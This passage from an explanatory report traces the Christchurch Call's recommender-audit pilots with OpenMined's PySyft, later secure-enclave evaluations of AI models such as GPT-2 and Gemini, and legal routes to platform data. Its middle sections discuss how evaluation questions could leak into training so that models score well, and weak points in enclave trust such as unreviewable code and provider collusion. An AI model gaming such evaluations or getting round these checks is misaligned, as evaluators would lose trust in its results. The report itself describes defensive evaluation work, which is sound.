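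The ties matter more for claims about the software. People who know PySyft well and can easily ask its developers for help are likely to find it easier to use than newcomers would. They may also have an interest in the pilot's success. A fairer test would be to give the same datasets to researchers with no connection to OpenMined and see whether they could reproduce the results.

### Did anyone study extremist content?

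No published account of the audits mentions a query about TVEC or radicalisation. The researchers may have run queries that the summaries leave out, but the summaries would almost certainly have included a finding on the initiative's central question. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) lists only the system's development, testing and deployment as achievements of the first phase.

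Dailymotion's suggestiveness score came closest to measuring extremism because it included violence, but it would be a poor substitute for a measure of extremism itself. An extremist recruiter speaking calmly to a camera could score close to zero, while a horror film trailer could score highly.

The datasets were also badly suited to studying radicalisation, which is a change in a person over time. The Dailymotion data described individual videos, so they could show which ones the algorithm favoured, but not whether a viewer moved from mild to extreme material. LinkedIn's log might have allowed researchers to follow members across sessions, if its rows were linked by user, but it left out everything below the first post. A proper study would need to follow the same people's recommendations over months and have the platform's moderators identify which were extremist.

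## What happened after the pilots?

The initiative doesn't appear to have gone beyond its first phase. OpenMined kept developing PySyft, but its best-known later projects test AI models instead of recommender systems.

Phase 1 ended on 11 November 2023, and the Christchurch Call published the technical report in 2024. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added the work to its portfolio of AI assurance techniques, probably that year. In *PySyft featured in UK DSIT Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*, OpenMined welcomed the listing as recognition. But OpenMined evidently wrote the entry, so it is not an independent assessment of the pilots.

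### Was there a second phase?

According to OpenMined, the technical report recommended studying more platforms and tracing how content spreads between them. The Paris Peace Forum published a project summary for the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, in which participants hoped to build a "global research network for algorithmic transparency". The summary gave no budget, timetable or new partners.

There is no known record of a second phase being funded or started, or of another platform joining. The Call still works on algorithms in some form. *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, a list of grants from the American philanthropic body Carnegie Corporation, includes a March 2026 grant whose description mentions tools "to counter algorithmic radicalization". The description doesn't mention OpenMined or access to platforms' data, so the tools may be unrelated to the pilots.

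It is also unclear whether LinkedIn or Dailymotion kept the access open after November 2023. If they closed it, other researchers can't rerun the queries or check the unexplained figures. OpenMined had criticised older arrangements for the same problem.

### The Christchurch Call becomes a foundation

Soon after the pilots, in November 2023, the Call's leaders agreed that New Zealand and France should build a more durable secretariat. In May 2024, New Zealand's new prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and President Macron announced the result in a *Joint Statement*, published by Scoop. The Christchurch Call Foundation, a non-governmental body based in Wellington, would take over from the government secretariat on 1 July, and New Zealand's public funding would end the day before. Ardern, who had been the prime minister's unpaid special envoy for the Call, became the foundation's patron.

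Luxon and Macron said that members of the Call and philanthropic donors had already pledged money, but they didn't name the donors or give amounts. Some technology experts doubted that the Call would survive without taxpayers' support, according to Newstalk ZB's *Christchurch Call achievements defended but tech experts question its future* (2024). It has survived so far, and Carnegie Corporation gave the foundation a 12-month grant in December 2024 to support its launch, then a 24-month grant in March 2026.

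Paul Ash, the foundation's chief executive, wrote in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (2026) that many multistakeholder forums had become "increasingly strained". He said some struggled to keep members involved or to cope with polarised politics, while attention and money moved to AI. He concluded that governments, companies and researchers now had fewer places to work through difficult problems together. Ash runs one of these forums, so he has an interest in making the case for them. His main example of the Call's success was its protocol for responding to terrorist attacks, and he didn't mention the algorithm initiative.

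The foundation has also moved towards AI. In November 2026 it presented Elevate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage people who are exploring extremist ideas. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, an adviser to the foundation, about tests of 11 chatbots. In some scenarios the user seeks information, and the chatbot should refuse or hold something back when appropriate. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid escalating it. A chatbot fails a scenario if most of the human judges fail it.

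This is close to the Call's original question about recommender systems, but it is easier to test with chatbots because a researcher can write the user's side of the conversation and read the replies. A recommender system's effects depend on a real person's history, which the platform holds.

### The enclave trial with Anthropic

OpenMined's next big test of PySyft was with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and the AI company Anthropic. It dealt with the problem of protecting both sides' secrets. In the recommender audits at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, only the platform had data to protect. In a safety test of an AI model, the company doesn't want to hand over the model, and the evaluator may also have secrets it doesn't want to send to the company, such as questions about biological weapons.

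The partners ran the test inside a secure enclave, or protected chip. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, described the 2024 trial:

1. Anthropic and the institute each set up a PySyft server, holding their own material and a mock version of it.
2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, and both organisations reviewed and approved it.
3. The enclave, on Microsoft's cloud, produced signed evidence of the software it was running, which both sides could check.
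4. The two servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave through encrypted connections.
5. The enclave ran the code, released the result to the researcher and shut down.

Neither side had real secrets to protect. The model was GPT-2, a public model OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions were five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a company would often want to hide. The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together, but it showed very little about protecting valuable assets.

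Excluding server setup, agreeing on and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so about 96% of the time went on human decisions. This suggests that faster computers would do little to speed up small tests like this one.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* concluded that the technique needed "significant efficiency improvements" before it would be viable for the most advanced models.

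### The tests of Google's Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller proprietary models, without either side seeing the other's material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark developer MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

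Google and the evaluators mainly wanted to keep test questions out of training data. If a company can see the questions, it may train later models on them, by accident or on purpose. Those models may then score well because they were trained on the answers. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce this risk, but the evaluator has to trust the company to follow them.

The enclave reduced the need for trust but did not remove it. An evaluator still needs to know that the company's code won't copy the questions and send them out, which is hard to check if the code is a trade secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposed letting the company hide parts of its code as long as the software confirmed that those parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave.

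The partners couldn't fully apply this to Gemini because some of Google's code relied on proprietary functions. Replacing those functions would have taken too much engineering work, so the evaluators could neither inspect all the code nor check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

Google owned the model, ran the cloud service that hosted the enclave, and provided the service that verified the enclave's software. The enclave's protection normally depends on the cloud provider not colluding with the chip's manufacturer. In this test, the cloud provider was also the company the evaluators were hiding their questions from. Evaluators would have more reason to trust an enclave that ran on another company's cloud and was verified independently.

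Trask and colleagues (2026) described the method but published no test scores, so the pilot, like much of the Christchurch work, mainly tested a means of access. It did go well beyond the GPT-2 trial in protecting real secrets. The pilot used a single graphics processor, and the next step would be to spread the work across many machines, which the largest models require.

The same approach could help with recommender systems. At Dailymotion, the researchers had to rely on the platform's own score for sexual and violent material. With an enclave, an outside body could check the platform's logs against a confidential list of known extremist videos and count how often the platform had recommended them. Neither side would see the other's data. The platform would still have to supply complete logs, and the count would include only videos that someone had already identified.

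### Reddit and other uses

OpenMined's closest follow-up at a social media company was with Reddit, which set out plans for researchers in May 2024. In early 2025, Beers and Toner reported that OpenMined had recently started a beta programme to give researchers bulk access to Reddit data. They mentioned it only briefly and didn't connect it with the Christchurch Call or report whether the data would include what Reddit's software had recommended to each user. Without those recommendations, researchers could study what people posted but not how the ranking affected what others saw.

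OpenMined also worked on projects further from social media. It worked with the national statistical agencies of the United States, Canada and Italy on joint analyses of their data. With the AI research group EleutherAI, it demonstrated how outsiders could query a non-public dataset used to train AI. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes the demonstration.

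By November 2025, OpenMined was also using the LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits to support a commercial idea very different from the Call's original aim. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* presents the audits as evidence for a market in which people and organisations could charge for the use of their data without handing it over.

### Does PySyft still need OpenMined's help?

When the UK government published its undated case study, *OpenMined*, pilots on private data still needed OpenMined's help. The software has clearly improved since then. The earlier enclave trial used only public material, but the Gemini tests used a company's real model and evaluators' real secrets.

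The Gemini tests don't show that an outside group can now use PySyft alone. Nine of the people who wrote the technical report were affiliated with OpenMined, and the lead author, Andrew Trask, was affiliated with both OpenMined and Google. The report also described "a high level of joint human coordination". In its announcement, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined invited interested institutions to contact a member of its staff. An organisation with confidential data would probably still want OpenMined's help, even if the software no longer requires it.

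The most time-consuming work in the Gemini tests was also outside the software. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had become the main bottleneck, whereas the researchers at Dailymotion had avoided an extensive legal review. The difference makes sense because the Gemini tests involved several organisations and secrets on both sides, but it suggests that more demanding audits may not save as much time as the pilots did.

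### Can access remain voluntary?

In the UK case study, OpenMined wrote that the success of the recommender audits showed that privacy, security and intellectual property were "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI systems.

The pilots didn't show that platforms can answer every useful question without handing over records, or that they can do so at a reasonable cost. In the Gemini tests, for example, Google's proprietary code prevented a full inspection even though the company wanted the project to succeed.

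Beers and Toner made the argument more carefully, writing that companies could no longer use these concerns as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. On this view, a company may still have a valid objection to a particular request, but should have to explain why no safer method would work. Beers and Toner are not fully independent of OpenMined, which has thanked their institute, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, among the organisations that gave PySyft early funding and support, and has thanked Toner by name.

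They also recognised that better software doesn't make an unwilling company cooperate. Google, for example, signed the Call but stayed out of the recommender initiative, then used PySyft four years later to test one of its Gemini models. Those tests could make Google's benchmark results more credible, while an audit of YouTube's recommendations might mainly bring bad publicity. Companies are more likely to volunteer for studies that could benefit them.

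Beers and Toner therefore proposed a legal safe harbour to protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions when they audit AI systems. They also proposed legal backing for important studies that a company would rather decline. Their example was the US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which three senators announced in December 2021. It would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The bill was still a proposal when Beers and Toner wrote in early 2025.

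The European Union already has a law of this kind. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project and the researcher's independence, funding and data security. If the regulator approves, it formally requests the data from the platform. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include the spread of illegal content, so a study of terrorist material could qualify.

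A platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously threaten security or trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. This is the main difference from the pilots, in which the platform had the final say.

The European Commission added detailed rules in a delegated act in July 2025. These let the regulator require a secure processing environment for sensitive data that only approved researchers can access and that logs their activity. PySyft could perhaps provide part of such a system, and OpenMined has suggested that its approach could help platforms comply with the Act. But PySyft normally shows researchers only mock data and results, which may be too restrictive for a study that needs to examine individual records.

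The law also doesn't cover every platform. The Commission's first list of platforms subject to these rules, published in April 2023, included LinkedIn but not Dailymotion. Smaller services can host a lot of extremist material without reaching the threshold, so researchers may still depend on those services' goodwill.

A legal duty also doesn't guarantee a useful audit. The Digital Services Act separately requires large platforms to pay for independent audits of their compliance. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) examined how the first round of audits handled the rules on recommender systems. These rules require platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, let users change their options and offer at least one version of the recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.

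Chapman found that the auditors used different definitions and methods, which made the results hard to compare. YouTube's auditor checked whether recommendations changed when a user selected different settings. Facebook's appears to have relied largely on documents, while X's couldn't run its planned tests because it lacked the resources. Chapman was particularly struck by how little the auditors wrote about using the platforms' own data. The researchers at LinkedIn and Dailymotion had no legal right to the logs, but could still analyse what the systems had recommended.
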